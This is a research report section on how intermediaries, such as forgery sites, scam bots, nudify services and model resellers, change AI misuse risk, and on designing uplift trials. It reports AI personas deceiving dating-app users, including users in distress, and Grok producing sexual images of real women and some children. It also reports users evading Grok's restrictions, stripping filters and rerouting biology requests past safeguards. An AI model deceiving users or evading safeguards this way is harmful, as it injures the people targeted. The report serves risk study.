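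Nazarenko pleaded guilty in February 2026 to conspiracy to commit fraud in connection with identification documents. According to the press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, OnlyFake offered driver's licences for all 50 US states, US passports and Social Security cards, and passports for about 56 other countries. It discounted bulk orders and sold packages of up to 1,000 documents. Customers generated at least 10,000 documents between about 2021 and 2024, and Nazarenko agreed to forfeit $1.2 million in proceeds. In June a judge sentenced him to the year he had already spent in custody, according to Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail*.

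At $15 each, 10,000 documents would bring in only $150,000, while $1.2 million would correspond to 80,000 documents, or more with bulk discounts. The prosecutors' figure of 10,000 is a minimum, so the real number may be several times higher. Prices may also have varied, and cryptocurrency from early sales may have gained value. The press release does not give the number of customers, and someone who bought 1,000 documents probably had a very different purpose from someone who bought one.

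OnlyFake's customers never had to forge a passport themselves, so a trial that asked novices to do so with a chatbot would have missed a large change in what an unskilled person could obtain. It would also have missed an even larger change in quantity, since one forger who spent a week on each document would need more than 190 years to make 10,000.

It is less clear how much of this was due to AI. eSecurity Planet's *Operator of AI Fake ID Platform Pleads Guilty* reports that, according to prosecutors, AI made the automation and scale possible. But the press release does not mention AI, and by Nazarenko's account to Cox, the automation came before the AI. The contribution of image models should therefore be measured against the automated site without AI, but the total of 10,000 documents is not broken down into the periods before and after AI. Crediting AI with the whole drop from a week's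 work to $15 would count ordinary programming as uplift.

Other sellers copied OnlyFake, and the FBI later shut down some of them. A count of OnlyFake's sales would miss this influence, but an estimate that added the copycats' sales would have to allow for customers who switched sellers.

### From a romance-scam bot to a network of dating apps

In August 2025 Anthropic described a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users that offered several AI models to people running romance scams. The bot advertised Claude as a "high EQ model" for writing emotionally intelligent replies, and used other models to improve profile pictures. It catered to different stages of a scam and to targets in the United States, Japan and Korea. Its messages and linked channels were mostly in Chinese.

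Users of this bot needed little skill with AI, because the operator had already chosen the models and arranged them around the tasks of a romance scam. The bot also helped people write in languages they did not speak well. A trial that gave novices an ordinary chatbot would miss some of this help, and the user count suggests it would also miss how many people such a service can reach. The 10,000 users can't all be counted as new scammers, because some may only have been curious and others may have run romance scams for years. Anthropic does not give the number of victims or compare users' results with the bot to their earlier results.

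A year later the company reported a much larger operation, which it calls a cousin of the bot. The operator ran the whole business itself rather than selling a tool to other scammers. According to Anthropic, a China-based app studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play many of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Users paid to keep chatting. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people and produced about 2.36 million messages. Typing that many by hand in the same two weeks would take about 340 people, each writing 500 messages a day.

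The studio still needed people because Claude could not make live video calls or follow a user back on social media. It recruited gig workers and mixed them in with the AI profiles, at a ratio of about one to three. Another company's model suggested three replies at a time for these workers, who only had to tap one. AI and human labour were complements, because the calls made the AI personas more believable and the personas gave a small number of callers many more people to convince. Face-swapping software may eventually replace some of the callers, but the studio would still have trouble with users who ask for a real social media account.

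Refusals did little to protect the targets. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and the scheme for making money was not visible in any single conversation. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled, including some where users disclosed serious illness or distress. Trial participants who openly ask a chatbot to help with a romance scam would therefore be refused more often than this studio was.

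With Claude, one business could hold more conversations at once. Anthropic found no new technique in the operation, and nothing in the case shows that Claude was more persuasive than an experienced human scammer. A trial that gives each novice a chatbot and one target to persuade would miss nearly all of this increase in scale, even if it measured the novice's skill perfectly.

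## What the market for sexual deepfakes shows

Making a sexual deepfake, an AI-generated nude or sexual image of a real person, used to involve several tasks. A nudify service now does all of them, and the customer supplies only a photograph and a small payment. A romance scam still involves several tasks, even when AI does some of them. Unlike a romance scam, a sexual deepfake doesn't require deceiving a bank or keeping up a conversation with the victim, so a seller can provide almost the whole offence as a service.

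### Hobbyists and the forum that taught them

*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reports that in December 2017 Reddit users were using a face-swap model to make fake nude pictures of female celebrities. In February 2018 Reddit banned their community, which had more than 90,000 subscribers. Many members moved to MrDeepFakes, a site with a video library and a forum.

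Han, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, collected the site's public pages in October and November 2023. They found almost 43,000 videos, with more than 1.5 billion views in total. Of the 1,942 people who appeared most often, 95.3% were women.

The researchers also read 25 threads of guides and tutorials to learn what it took to make a video. Creators needed a powerful graphics card, skill with complicated software and many images of the target's face. Experienced members recommended 3,000 to 15,000 images, which may be one reason most targets were actors or musicians. Although the software was free, half of the threads in the sections on making sexual videos were about troubleshooting.

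The forum made each of these obstacles smaller. Members shared collections of face pictures, wrote guides and answered questions, and some experts offered private tutoring. Of 3,256 question threads, 80.6% got a reply, with a median wait of 3.4 hours. Newcomers with accounts less than 45 days old started 39.3% of the threads. Participants in the Active Site laboratory trial, who could not post, would have missed most of this help.

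A reply did not necessarily solve the problem, and some kinds of help were scarce. Only 8% of the threads requesting a new collection of face pictures received a link to a file. Han and colleagues also cite an experiment by Mehta and colleagues, in which non-experts made deepfakes fairly easily but could not make them realistic.

Whether those non-experts succeeded depends on the harm in question. Ding and Suresh (2025), in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, point out that people suffer psychological and reputational harm even from images that are visibly fake or watermarked. A trial that counted only realistic images as successes would therefore understate what novices could do.

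### Paying an expert

People who did not want to learn to make deepfakes could pay someone on the same forum to make them. Han and colleagues found 830 paid requests for videos, and 94.7% of them got a reply, typically within 16 hours. Sellers asked for $87.50 on average. Buyers needed no technical skill, only money and a way to judge sellers. The site helped by giving trusted creators a badge.

Commissions also made it easier to target private individuals. The site's rules allowed only celebrities, but one buyer asked for a video of someone they called their partner, and later reported receiving it within a week of sending a few photographs. This is a single case, and the buyer may have lied about the relationship, but it shows that an expert could sometimes make a video from far fewer pictures than the guides recommended.

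Each commission still took an expert's time, as each hand-edited passport did before OnlyFake automated its forgeries. By 2023, software was beginning to remove the need for an expert. Forum members linked to 141 software projects, 17 of which could make a deepfake from little data, in some cases a single picture. Some projects had filters against sexual content, but members found ways to remove them and shared the results. Han and colleagues describe a market that had split into quick, cheap fakes from apps and expensive custom work from experts.

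MrDeepFakes closed in May 2025, when customers already had plenty of alternatives. Ding and colleagues report that a service provider had cut the site off permanently and that the site had lost data.

### One photograph

Easy and difficult tools were in use at the same time. In 2019, an undressing app already had more than 95,000 users while hobbyists were still training face-swap models. The app's makers withdrew it that June after a public backlash. Later services used better image models and worked more like ordinary online shops.

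Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, went through 20 nudify sites in July 2024 as a customer would, from the landing page to deleting the account. Nineteen specialised in undressing women. At the cheapest paid level, an image cost $0.31 on average. One site, which passed the photograph to human "experts" who used AI tools, charged $20, about 65 times as much. One site is too few for a firm estimate, but the gap gives an idea of how much of the price had been for labour.

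For ethical reasons, the researchers did not upload anyone's picture, so the study did not test whether the sites delivered what they promised. Eight of the sites offered free undressing with the result blurred or watermarked, which lets customers see roughly what they would be buying. A novice who buys malware has no such easy way to check it. Worthless products may therefore be less common among nudify services than in the hacking market, though nobody seems to have counted them.

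Five sites also sold automated access to their model, for $20 to $299, so that other people could offer the same service under their own names without training or running a model. Gibson and colleagues compare nudify services to malware rental, and this reselling makes the two more alike.

| Route | What the person who wants the image supplies | What others supply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working alone with a face-swap model | Thousands of pictures, software skill, a powerful computer | Free software |
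| Working with a forum's help | The same, with less searching and trial and error | Guides, answers, some picture collections |
| Commissioning an expert | Money, the target's name or some pictures | All the technical work |
| Customising a newer image model | A few dozen pictures or fewer, some software skill | The base model, guides, add-ons |
| Using a nudify service | One photograph, a small payment | Everything else |

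### The market in 2026

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies online harm, found 181 sites that turn uploaded photographs of real people into sexual images or videos. ISD's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) estimates that these sites had a combined total of more than 40 million unique visitors a month. Some people probably visited several sites, so the number of individuals may be much lower.

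The market also has fewer sellers than sites. When ISD looked more closely at 28 of the sites, it found at least 12 groups of web addresses that seemed to share an operator. Operators use several sites to attract different customers and to stay in business if one address goes down. Counting every new site as a new competitor would therefore overestimate how fast the market is growing.

The ten most popular sites received 161 million visits between December 2025 and February 2026. Social networks sent 5.79 million of these, or 3.6%. YouTube sent the most, 1.82 million (31.5% of the social traffic), followed by X with 1.3 million. Search engines sent a quarter of all visits, and just over half were direct, meaning the traffic data could not identify a link that brought the visitor there.

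ISD contrasts these figures with earlier research that treated specialised communities as the route to these sites. The traffic data can't show how many visitors come through such communities, because someone who hears about a site in a private group and types in its address counts as a direct visitor. But the data do show that large numbers of people arrive from ordinary websites, without having to join a criminal forum.

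Part of the reason is that promoters get paid. One site claims to have paid more than $2.6 million in commissions, at rates of up to 40%. If that is true, promoters brought in at least $6.5 million in sales. The claim is also an advertisement to new promoters, so it may be inflated.

ISD also asked six leading chatbots for a list of nudify apps, and all six refused. The three most-used search engines in the UK each returned links to such apps on the first page of results. Such easy access through search could badly mislead someone running an ordinary uplift study. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both arms have a search engine, only the treatment arm has a chatbot, and the task is a harmless stand-in for digitally undressing someone. If 90% of each arm succeeds by finding a site that can do the task, measured uplift is zero. But if only 10% could have made a convincing image before image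 models existed, those models have raised success by 80 percentage points. The zero is correct for the chatbot, but it leaves out the effect of the image models that both arms use through the sites.

### Teachers, promoters and freelancers

People still gather to teach and trade, even though the easiest services need no instruction. *Characterizing Resource Sharing Practices* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) examines 282,154 comments on an anonymous message board and 78,308 posts and comments on Reddit, all from June to November 2025.

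On Reddit, 3,683 posts and comments named a commercial nudify app. Two-thirds contained a referral link, which typically earns the poster credits or a commission, so most of the discussion of these apps was at least partly advertising. In October 2025, the operator of the most-mentioned app reserved the right to cancel users' rewards. Promotion of that app then fell sharply, although some promoters moved to other apps.

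On the message board, people preferred to run image models on their own computers. They shared guides, models and small add-on files that adapt a model to one person's appearance. An add-on can require as few as 20 pictures, whereas MrDeepFakes members had recommended thousands. Running a model locally takes more skill than using a nudify service, but users don't pay a seller, and no company can see what they make.

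The board was better at teaching people to make images than at making images for them. Medeiros and colleagues counted 17,702 requests for someone else to make an image, but could match only 62 to a response. These counts are uncertain because the program that labelled the posts made a fair number of mistakes, and some people may have answered without using the reply function. Even so, a person who wanted an image had good reason to learn the method or pay for a service.

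The study also provides the most direct evidence on mentors in this market. Among the few users who posted under a name, 71 took part in other ways before they started posting sexual deepfakes, and 40 of those 71 had already exchanged posts with people who taught the methods. Medeiros and colleagues conclude that these teachers help turn onlookers into creators, and suggest targeting the teachers.

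That may be true, but the figure is weak evidence for it, because people who already intend to make images are more likely to seek out a teacher. To judge the teachers' effect, we would at least need to know how many of the 219 named users who never posted such images had also been in contact with a teacher. In addition, more than 95% of posts were anonymous, and users who choose a name may be unusually committed.

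Experts for hire also advertise on a mainstream site. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces*, by Dawoud, Cuevas and Sundara Raman, identified 593 listings for AI-generated sexual content in November 2025 data from Fiverr, a freelance marketplace that forbids such content. In a check, the language model that sorted the listings missed more than a quarter of the sexual ones, so 593 is a minimum. Of the listings identified, 20.7% offered to train a custom model, and 82.8% advertised features that could be used for deepfakes, such as face-swapping.

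Many of the 593 listings offered an invented "AI influencer" for subscription sites, and only 1.4%, about eight, asked for reference photographs of real people. They should therefore not all be counted as offers of abuse. Fewer than half had ever made a sale. The listings show that it is easy to hire someone for custom training, but not how often buyers use the results against a person.

Three-quarters of the sellers had joined in 2025, compared with 28% in Fiverr's ordinary AI categories. Dawoud and colleagues suggest that the closure of MrDeepFakes may have contributed to a surge in the summer. The timing fits, but if Fiverr regularly removes sellers who break its rules, those who remain will tend to be new.

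### What is clear and what nobody has measured

The market for sexual deepfakes is the clearest example of packaging in this report. The customer of a nudify service doesn't write a prompt, choose a model or deal with a refusal. The customer also has nothing left to do once the result arrives, whereas someone who buys a hacking tool still has to find a target, and someone who buys a forged passport still has to get it past a check.

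Ding and Suresh call the open-source face-swap models and the nearly 200 programs built around them a "malicious technical ecosystem", and argue that the usual safeguards don't address it. Blocking certain words in prompts, for example, works only if the user types a prompt. Testing a model with hostile prompts helps only if the developer wants it to refuse, and the makers of these tools built them for abuse. Removing one program achieves little because others replace it.

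The same argument applies to uplift studies, since a test of how one company's model responds to a novice provides no information about these programs. But individual models may still matter. According to ISD, nudify tools typically run on general-purpose image models that anyone can download. If so, releasing such a model affects every service that sellers later build on it.

How much any one model contributed is unknown. Ding and colleagues knew of no study that had traced nudify apps back to the models they use, and the apps do not usually name those models.

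There is also no randomized comparison of people with and without these services. The price, the number of steps and the number of visits all suggest a large effect, but some customers would have edited a photograph by hand or commissioned a fake without them. Visits are a poor measure of how many images were made, and downloads can be a worse one. A widely quoted total of 705 million downloads for apps that can undress people includes app-store products that also have other uses. ISD takes that figure from the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group.

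Surveys come closer to measuring the harm. Dawoud and colleagues summarise one by Umbach and colleagues, who asked more than 16,000 people in ten countries about synthetic intimate images. Of those surveyed, 2.2% said they had been victims and 1.8% admitted doing it to someone else. Some offenders will not have admitted it, and one survey cannot show how much AI services raised the rate. But repeated surveys could show whether more people are doing it, including those who never post on a forum.

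### When the mainstream product does it

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began replying to women's photographs and asking Grok, the site's built-in chatbot, to remove or change the women's clothes. Grok posted the altered pictures in the same public thread. Ding and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that Grok was producing more than 6,700 sexualised images an hour, including some of children.

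ISD found more than 428,000 posts asking for changes to a woman's clothing or appearance between November 2025 and 1 April 2026, most of them from late December to 11 January. At the rate Bloomberg reported, Grok would have made one image per post in 64 hours. Either the peak was short or ISD's search missed many requests, so neither figure gives a reliable total.

Grok is an important exception in this market because these users did not need a nudify service, a guide or a forum. A test of the model alone, with one novice and one photograph, would have shown within minutes that Grok could make these images, but not how many people would use it to do so. Millions of users already had the button in front of them, they could copy each other's requests, and the woman in the picture was likely to see the result. ISD concludes from such requests that many users wanted to humiliate or control their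 targets, and a private tool serves that purpose less well.

Intermediaries still played some part. Ordinary users could simply ask Grok, but more determined users worked together to get around its remaining restrictions. In a Telegram channel with thousands of users, people shared ways to make Grok produce what it was supposed to refuse. On the message board that Medeiros and colleagues studied, Grok already accounted for 12.9% of mentions of specific models in the months before the scandal.

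X limited Grok's image editing to paying users on 9 January, although journalists found that free users could still reach it through other apps and pages. Further safeguards followed on 14 January. ISD counted about 33,000 requests in February and 15,000 in March, by which time Grok seemed to have stopped complying. The safeguards probably explain much of the fall, though news coverage was fading as well. Nobody has shown how many of the people making these requests moved to nudify services.

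### Laws that cover the intermediary

Most laws on sexual deepfakes address the person who makes or shares an image. Ding and colleagues read 63 US state laws and found that only five explicitly addressed technology companies or toolmakers. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 bans sharing such images and requires platforms to remove reported ones within 48 hours. According to Medeiros and colleagues, it does not cover people who teach the methods or promote the apps, and some users of the message board knew this. Minnesota went further in May 2026 by banning websites, apps and other services that nudify pictures, although the ban does not cover the underlying models.

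The UK's Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, makes it a crime to supply nudification tools. The bill the government introduced in 2025 also extended the existing offence of possessing a manual on how to abuse children sexually to include guides on making abuse images of children with AI. That offence is unusual because it covers instructions, which most laws do not. It would not cover guides to making images of adults. The wording in the final Act may differ, and the extension may not yet be in force, because royal assent does not bring every part of an Act into effect.

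The EU's ban has a wider scope. Negotiators agreed on it in May 2026 after the outrage over Grok, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). The ban covers systems that generate sexual or intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) reports that companies may not put a system on the EU market for that purpose, or sell one without reasonable safety measures to prevent it from generating such material. The first rule fits a nudify service, and the second could apply to a general product such as Grok.

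The ban is part of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which came into force on 27 July, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act’s Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* reports that the ban applies from 2 December 2026. ISD's traffic figures end months before that date, so they cannot show whether the ban reduces visits.

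Enforcement will be difficult because operators spread their businesses across countries. ISD could identify 14 companies behind the sites it studied, and none was registered solely in a country with transparent ownership rules. One popular service had registrations in England and Belize and placed its terms under Estonian law. Regulators may get further with the companies these sites depend on, since a single provider delivers or protects 58% of the sites.

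Pressure on such companies has had mixed results. By June 2026, after press coverage earlier in the year, ISD's searches of the Apple and Google stores no longer turned up apps openly sold for undressing people. But when a large model-sharing site banned models of real people in 2025, users saved more than 5,000 of these models and uploaded them elsewhere. People with a copy of a model on their own computers can keep using it without a seller, a host or an app store.

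## Whether evidence from crime markets carries over to biological weapons

Uplift trials and studies of intermediaries mostly cover different crimes. Of the trials described so far, the largest (Amazon's, with 527 people) covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and the longest (Active Site's) took place in a biology laboratory. Researchers have studied sellers, mentors and ready-made tools mainly in fraud, hacking and image abuse. Such help matters a lot to scammers, but leaving it out of a biology trial would understate the risk only if similar help exists for people who want biological weapons.

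### Why an open market is unlikely

Six conditions helped the markets for scams, hacking tools and sexual deepfakes grow. The last column of the table is inference, since there is no open market in biological weapons to study.

| Condition | Scams, hacking and sexual deepfakes | Biological weapons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeat customers | Gangs keep needing new documents, accounts and messages | Very few people want one, and hardly anyone would buy twice |
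| Profit | Many buyers earn money from what they buy, and deepfakes are cheap | Most buyers would earn nothing |
| Quick feedback | Seconds for an image, days for a scam | Months, with no safe way to test the result |
| Cheap copying | Software and templates cost almost nothing to copy | Text is easy to copy, but laboratory skill is not |
| Tolerance by hosts | Search engines, app stores and messaging apps have all carried the trade | Companies and governments have strong reasons to act at once |
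| Low risk to the seller | OnlyFake's operator spent about a year in custody | Up to life in prison under US law |

Slow feedback may be the biggest obstacle to a market in instructions for biological weapons. Some nudify sites show a blurred result before the customer pays, but Anthropic expects, in a February 2026 risk report, that making a biological weapon would take months. A customer with useless instructions would find out late, could not safely complain, and might not know whether the instructions or their own work had failed. Sellers would therefore struggle to build a reputation, and a sensible buyer would suspect any advertiser of being a fraudster or a police officer.

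A package is also more expensive when it has so few customers. If one costs $100,000 to develop, 10,000 customers can cover that at $10 each, but three would have to pay more than $33,000 each.

These obstacles make a commercial trade unlikely, but people can get help without one. Someone who shares a group's aims may help it for free, and a government can pay for work that no market would support. A single case could also do more harm than thousands of sales of hacking tools. Anthropic notes that terrorist attacks with chemical and biological weapons have been rare and have caused limited casualties, but argues that even a modest increase in the risk should be treated as a high priority.

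### Access to models is already for sale

People who sell access to AI models don't need customers who want weapons, so most of the obstacles in the table don't apply to them. In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic describes a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. The platform's developer later changed it to send sensitive biology requests to more permissive models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days. Another reseller served more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom had Claude draft an entire grant application for virus research in about an hour.

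The researchers in these cases were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. But someone who did intend harm could buy the same kind of access, and the seller might never learn what it was for.

Lawful businesses can provide access by accident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms. About 50,000 people had access to models without these filters and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted these people, and many of the vendors could not have screened out even a malicious person with a basic technical background. The figures do not show that anyone misused this access.

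Switching the filters off in a biology trial, as Active Site did, is therefore less artificial than it may seem.

### Lawful help

Much of the help a novice in biology might want is lawful and unrelated to weapons. Videos and courses teach general laboratory skills. Community laboratories let members of the public do experiments, and contract research firms do them for paying customers. Lawful demand supports all of these, so they don't depend on a market for weapons.

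Lawful help also existed before chatbots, so a realistic control arm would have some of it too. Unlike most criminal sellers, the people who provide it may notice and report something suspicious. A supervisor can ask about an odd experiment, and a firm can turn down an order. If a model replaces a human helper, an offender may gain no skill and still become harder to catch. A trial that measures only task completion would then show no uplift. The model's developer may notice instead, as Anthropic did in the cases above, but not if the offender runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

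### What a teacher adds to text

The more a task depends on tacit knowledge, the more useful a teacher who can spot mistakes is compared with text. A video cannot correct the viewer, and a chatbot can correct the user based only on what the user describes or photographs.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, as one of the main bottlenecks for novices. One of its tests has 60 multiple-choice questions meant to be obscure to anyone who does not know people in the field or has not tried the procedure. The model got 63% right, compared with 80% for the experts' most common answers. Counting its refusals and partial answers as correct raises its score to 90%. This adds 16 questions, and the model would have needed to get at least 11 of them right to beat the experts.

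Even a perfect score on the multiple-choice test would not show that a model can replace a teacher, though it would be better evidence that the model can replace a well-connected colleague. Someone has already put the test's answers into words, so they are unpublished knowledge rather than tacit knowledge in the strict sense.

In its February report, Anthropic says experts disagree about how important tacit knowledge is. If it is very important, a skilled partner could greatly change how much a model adds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attempt requires both a good plan and good laboratory work. A novice gets the plan right 50% of the time and the laboratory work right 2% of the time, so 1% of attempts succeed. A model that raises the planning rate to 90% raises overall success to 1.8%. If an experienced partner does the laboratory work and gets it right 50% of the time, the same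 model raises overall success from 25% to 45%.

The ratio is 1.8 in both cases, but the gain is 0.8 percentage points for the novice alone and 20 for the pair. However, the model would add nothing if the partner could have made an equally good plan.

Real groups do not always combine their skills this well. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, had money and members with graduate degrees, but its attempts at biological attacks failed.

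### Novices or people with some training

Some critics think novice trials study the wrong people. Someone with training in biology knows what to ask, can recognise a bad answer and may lack only one or two skills. They would benefit from a better model before a complete beginner would, so novice trials would give a late warning. Not all past attackers were novices. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001.

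Tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 support part of this argument. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic reports that the model gave optimistic plans and played down practical obstacles until users challenged it. Users who knew how to challenge it caught more of its errors. Science fellows at the company who tested the model had to rely on their own expertise to get useful answers.

Anthropic was also less confident about trained people when it assessed other models. It considered Claude Sonnet 5's uplift limited for people who could not otherwise make biological weapons, but was uncertain how much the model might speed up experts. It thought Claude Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced groups.

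The best argument for studying novices is that there are so many of them. If a country had 250 million adults with no training in biology and 250,000 with training, and one person in a million in each group wanted to cause mass deaths, there would be on average 250 such novices and 0.25 such trained people. Raising each novice's chance of success by 0.01 percentage points would then add as many expected attacks as raising each trained person's chance by 10 points. But the number of novices makes no difference if they all fail at the same step, because then their chances don't rise at all.

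Trained people may also need a model less, because they can already do much of what it offers. Models may also let more people do work that once required training. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that models are making parts of expert judgment cheap and widely available, which lowers a barrier that has limited the number of potential attackers.

Novice trials are still worth running, but a null result for novices is poor evidence about anyone else. Intermediaries also make the distinction between novices and experts less clear. A novice with a trained partner can do more than a novice alone, and a trained person who works faster with a model can help several others. Separate trials of lone novices and lone experts would miss both effects.

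### Whom developers have in mind

Anthropic and OpenAI already set separate thresholds for people with little training and for more capable groups. A model crosses Anthropic's lower threshold if it could give individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds significant help with known weapons. It crosses the higher threshold, which concerns new weapons, if a well-resourced team could use it instead of recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists. OpenAI's "High" level covers models that could help novices create known threats. Its "Critical" level covers models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole engineering process without human intervention.

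Anthropic's higher threshold thus treats the model as a substitute for the specialist, a human intermediary. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an earlier version covered assistance to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and Anthropic called the change a clarification. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi worries that the new wording covers only substitution for scarce experts. A model that made a team's own specialist much more productive would be a complement and might not cross the threshold.

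*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) describes Amazon's threshold, which a model crosses by giving expert-level, interactive instruction that enables a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a weapon. In the outside assessment the paper reports, three experts graded the model's answers to 120 prompts, but no learner took part. The model answered 78 of the prompts directly, and those answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. The assessors judged this ability necessary but not sufficient to cross the threshold. Amazon's later planning study did include human users.

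None of these definitions specifies whether a novice has a mentor or a course. In February, Anthropic assumed that non-experts would need dozens of answers from a model over weeks or months, so it worried most about jailbreaks that keep working across many questions. It acknowledged that someone might instead get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further AI help, and said it would be less confident in its safeguards in that case. A mentor could make this more likely by answering the remaining questions. Anthropic does plan for sellers of access, and it pays outside firms to look for markets in jailbreaks and leaked login keys.

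One exercise in Anthropic's September tests did include help with AI, pairing five PhD biologists with experts in using language models. The teams had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams had specialists in plant disease, and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Since every team had both the model and an AI expert, the exercise cannot show how much the AI experts contributed.

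Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.1 does not cross the higher threshold also depends heavily on evaluations that may have involved fewer than ten experts, according to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*. The review agrees with the conclusion but criticises the lack of an outside assessment.

### What carries over

Effect sizes from crime markets do not carry over to biology, because they depend on factors such as repeat customers and easy copying. The direction of the effect may not carry over either. Ready-made scripts can substitute for a model in hacking, but a novice in a laboratory has no equivalent to download. No trial has tested whether a skilled partner makes a model more or less useful in the laboratory.

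The method of checking a study's assumptions does carry over, and it can change how one reads a result. In its February report, Anthropic describes a trial in which people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average and those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much, although every plan had critical failures. Anthropic's threshold for stronger safeguards was 2.8 times. If a mentor had helped the internet-only group reach 36%, no model could have crossed that threshold, because 2.8 times 36% is more than 100%. The model would have looked safer even if people with both the mentor and the model had written better plans than anyone in the actual trial.

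## How to design a trial that includes intermediaries

Giving the control arm a mentor can change whether a model crosses a threshold, so researchers need to choose what help each arm gets before they see any results. The right choice depends on the decision the trial will inform.

### The decision

A developer releasing an open-weight model needs something close to the total effect, because other people will build on the model and the developer cannot withdraw it. A company deciding whether to loosen the filters on a hosted model may only need the fixed-package effect, because it can watch for new packages and reverse the decision. Someone deciding how much to correct the results of older studies of novices working alone needs the interaction effect, which is much more expensive to measure.

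A written decision rule also helps. In Amazon's trial, Gupta and colleagues decided in advance that uplift would count as material only if a difference was statistically significant and was at least 10% of the measure's scale. The difference also had to appear both among people who wrote an attack plan with the model from the start and among people who used it to revise a plan they had written without it. Only the results for radiological weapons met this rule. Amazon then added safeguards and retested the model, which no longer exceeded the thresholds.

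A trial with intermediaries allows more comparisons between arms, so its decision rule should also name which two arms to compare. Otherwise a developer could run four arms and emphasise whichever difference looks most harmless.

### The actor

Zhang proposes a taxonomy for describing the offender an evaluation represents, meant especially for open-weight models. It has six attributes with 29 tiers in total. The last column of the table below applies it to an invented buyer of a criminal service.

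| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | A lone buyer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical sophistication with AI | Prompts through existing interfaces | Advances the whole field | Lowest tier |
| Prior knowledge of the harmful subject | None | Intuitive mastery | None |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a small cluster | An institution of 100 or more | One person |
| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, lasting facilities | A home computer |
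| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | $1,000 to $50,000 |
| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Over six months | One to six months |
| Bought-in help (not in the taxonomy) | | | A hosted tool and a seller who answers questions |

The taxonomy covers intermediaries only indirectly. Financial capacity includes money for outside services, and infrastructure can belong to someone else. But the buyer above falls into the lowest technical tier even if the tool they rent came from someone several tiers higher. In one example, Zhang places a criminal gang of five in the tier for actors who own and control their infrastructure, although the gang uses commercial hacking tools and rented infrastructure. By the taxonomy's definitions, resources that a third party can take away belong one tier lower. A seventh line for bought-in help would make dependence on third parties explicit.

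Zhang also gives design advice for each attribute. For example, if the offender already knows part of the task, researchers can give participants that part as a hint, so that they don't fail at a step where the real offender would not need AI. Hints could also be a cheap substitute for a course, though participants would then skip the work of learning.

### The control arm

The control arm should have the help that offenders could get before the new model came out. Depending on the crime, that could mean a downloaded toolkit, a written playbook, a supervisor or an older AI model.

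Researchers who run uplift studies do not agree on what a control arm should contain. Paskov and colleagues contacted 53 of them and interviewed 16 in July and August 2025. The interviewees discussed 16 studies, seven of which dealt at least partly with worst-case misuse. Fourteen interviewees worked at US institutions. Only one worked at an AI company, so the interviews may miss problems that are common at those companies.

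The interviewees suggested stating which tool or way of working the AI replaces. They also suggested agreeing on standard sets of resources for common settings, so that "internet" control arms would be the same across studies. A standard set for hacking novices might contain a search engine, a collection of ready-made programs and a forum where they can post. Giving the control arm some human contact is feasible, since *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* describes a randomized study in which people without AI could discuss the material with peers.

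A standard set would also limit a conflict of interest. A developer that wants to report low uplift can do so by giving the control arm an excellent mentor whom few offenders could find. The help should match what a typical offender gets, and someone outside the company should choose it.

### The treatment arm

Participants in the treatment arm should get both the model and the help likely to exist once the model is public. Researchers can't observe that help before the release, but they can imitate some of it. For example, a skilled user could spend two weeks with the unreleased model and write the kind of guide that would appear on a forum a month after launch.

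Participants should also be able to use other models, as offenders can. Zhang and colleagues gave their biology novices several models at once. They point out that a study with only one model does not capture how people check one model's answer against another's.

The interviewees also raised the problem of uneven skill with AI. If one arm gets more experienced users by chance, their skill can look like an effect of the model. If both arms have too few experienced users, the result may not apply to practised offenders. The interviewees suggested testing people's AI skill when recruiting, balancing it between the arms, giving introductory training or adjusting for skill in the analysis. Amazon tried to balance chatbot experience across its groups.

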